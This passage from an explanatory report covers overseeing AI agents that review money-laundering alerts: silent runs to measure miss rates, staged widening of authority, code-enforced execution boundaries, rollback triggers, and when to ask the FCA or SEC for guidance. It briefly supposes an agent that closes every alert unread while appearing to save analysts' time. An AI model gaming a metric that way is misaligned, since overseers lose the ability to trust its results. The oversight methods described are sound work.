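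The public survey figures are similarly limited because they count firms, not decisions. A firm among the 46% might let its agent close a few routine alerts a week or thousands a day. The figures also omit what an outsider would need to judge an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts or checks new customers: how many cases it closed alone, how many of those an independent check found to be wrong, what share it escalated, and how many escalated cases needed a person.

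A vendor's figure for analysts' time saved doesn't show whether an agent handles alerts correctly, because an agent that closed every alert unread would save all the time analysts spend on them. The share of real violations the agent closed by mistake would reveal this failure, so a firm should ask the vendor for that figure first, along with how the vendor identified the violations.

### Widening an agent's authority in steps

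A firm that lacks such evidence can collect its own by giving the agent more authority gradually. It can begin with a silent run, in which the agent decides every alert but its decisions have no effect. Analysts handle the same alerts as usual without seeing the agent's decisions, and the firm then compares the two sets.

The silent run has to be long enough to include at least 149 real violations, because by the earlier calculation the agent must catch that many without a miss for the firm to certify a 2% limit on the agent's miss rate. If 5% of alerts are real violations, that takes about 3,000 alerts, or six weeks for a firm that receives 500 a week. If the agent misses three of 150 violations, its observed miss rate is 2%, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

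The analysts' decisions can be wrong, so when the agent and an analyst disagree, a senior investigator should decide the case without knowing which decision was the agent's. The investigator should also check a sample of the alerts that both would have closed, since both may make the same mistakes.

In the next stage, which corresponds to Mills's level 3, analysts see the agent's recommendation before they decide. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that the agent is right, because some of them will follow it. A firm that skips the silent run and starts here may see agreement rise and conclude that the agent is improving, when its analysts have only come to trust it more.

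If the results hold up, the firm can let the agent close one type of alert on its own. Mills expects firms to automate routine and easily reversed tasks first. Closing an alert is reversible only if someone later notices the mistake, and a money launderer whose alert was wrongly closed won't report it. The firm should therefore keep sending a random sample of closed alerts to investigators.

Code outside the model should control which types of alert the agent may close. The AI Consortium discussed such "execution boundaries", which separate a model's reasoning from the actions a system carries out. A firm can then widen the agent's authority by adding an alert type to a list, or narrow it within minutes by removing one.

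The firm should decide in advance what would make it reduce the agent's authority. One of the consortium's working groups proposed handling failures in sequence: identify the type of failure, detect it through observable signals, collect the minimum evidence to diagnose it, and apply controls chosen beforehand. For example, if investigators find two real violations in a month's sample of closed alerts of one type, the firm could return that type to analysts until it knows why the agent missed them. After a rule is amended or the model is updated, the firm should return the affected alert types to a silent run.

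### Asking a regulator instead of a reviewer

An internal reviewer and a regulator can both answer a question about an unclear rule, but their answers have different effects.

| | Internal reviewer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| What the answer settles | What the firm does in this case | How the regulator reads the rule on the facts described |
| Likely wait | Minutes to days | Often weeks or longer |
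| Protection if the firm follows it | Shows that the firm took care | May prevent enforcement by that regulator |
| Main risk | The regulator may disagree | The answer may be strict, and the question reveals the firm's practice |

Written guidance from a regulator can give a firm valuable protection. Under the FCA's Handbook, if a firm follows written guidance that the FCA gave it individually, in the circumstances the guidance covers, the FCA will treat the firm as having complied with the part of the rule that the guidance addresses. The guidance doesn't affect the rights of third parties, so a customer could still sue and a court could read the rule differently. In the United States, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission can state in a no-action letter that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts described, but the letter doesn't bind a court either.

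Other kinds of contact with a regulator offer less protection. The FCA's AI Lab helps firms develop and test agents, and its support for applicants helps technology companies find out whether they need authorisation. UK Finance values the FCA's sandboxes, where firms can test systems on synthetic data with the regulator's help. A successful test could teach a firm a lot about its agent, but it doesn't mean the FCA has approved the agent's threshold or its reading of a rule. Mills recommends that the AI Lab develop the ability to assess models without becoming a certification body. The FCA also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms and technology providers, which may shape future policy but won't settle cases that firms must decide now.

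In the conflict case, the firm can't wait for a regulator's reply. It should have a reviewer decide whether to send the notice, or send it anyway if an unnecessary notice would do little harm. It can then ask the regulator whether a sibling's sales job at a fund company makes a conflict material. The question should include the facts, both readings and which one the firm is using in the meantime. The agent can apply the answer to later cases with the same facts, as it would an internal ruling.

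Asking also carries a risk, because the question may show that the firm has treated such conflicts as immaterial for years. If the answer is strict, the firm may have to reopen those cases. A firm that does not want to reveal its own files can ask through a trade association, as UK Finance's members did about human oversight. The reply will probably be general, though, and the firm will still need someone to decide whether it covers the case at hand.
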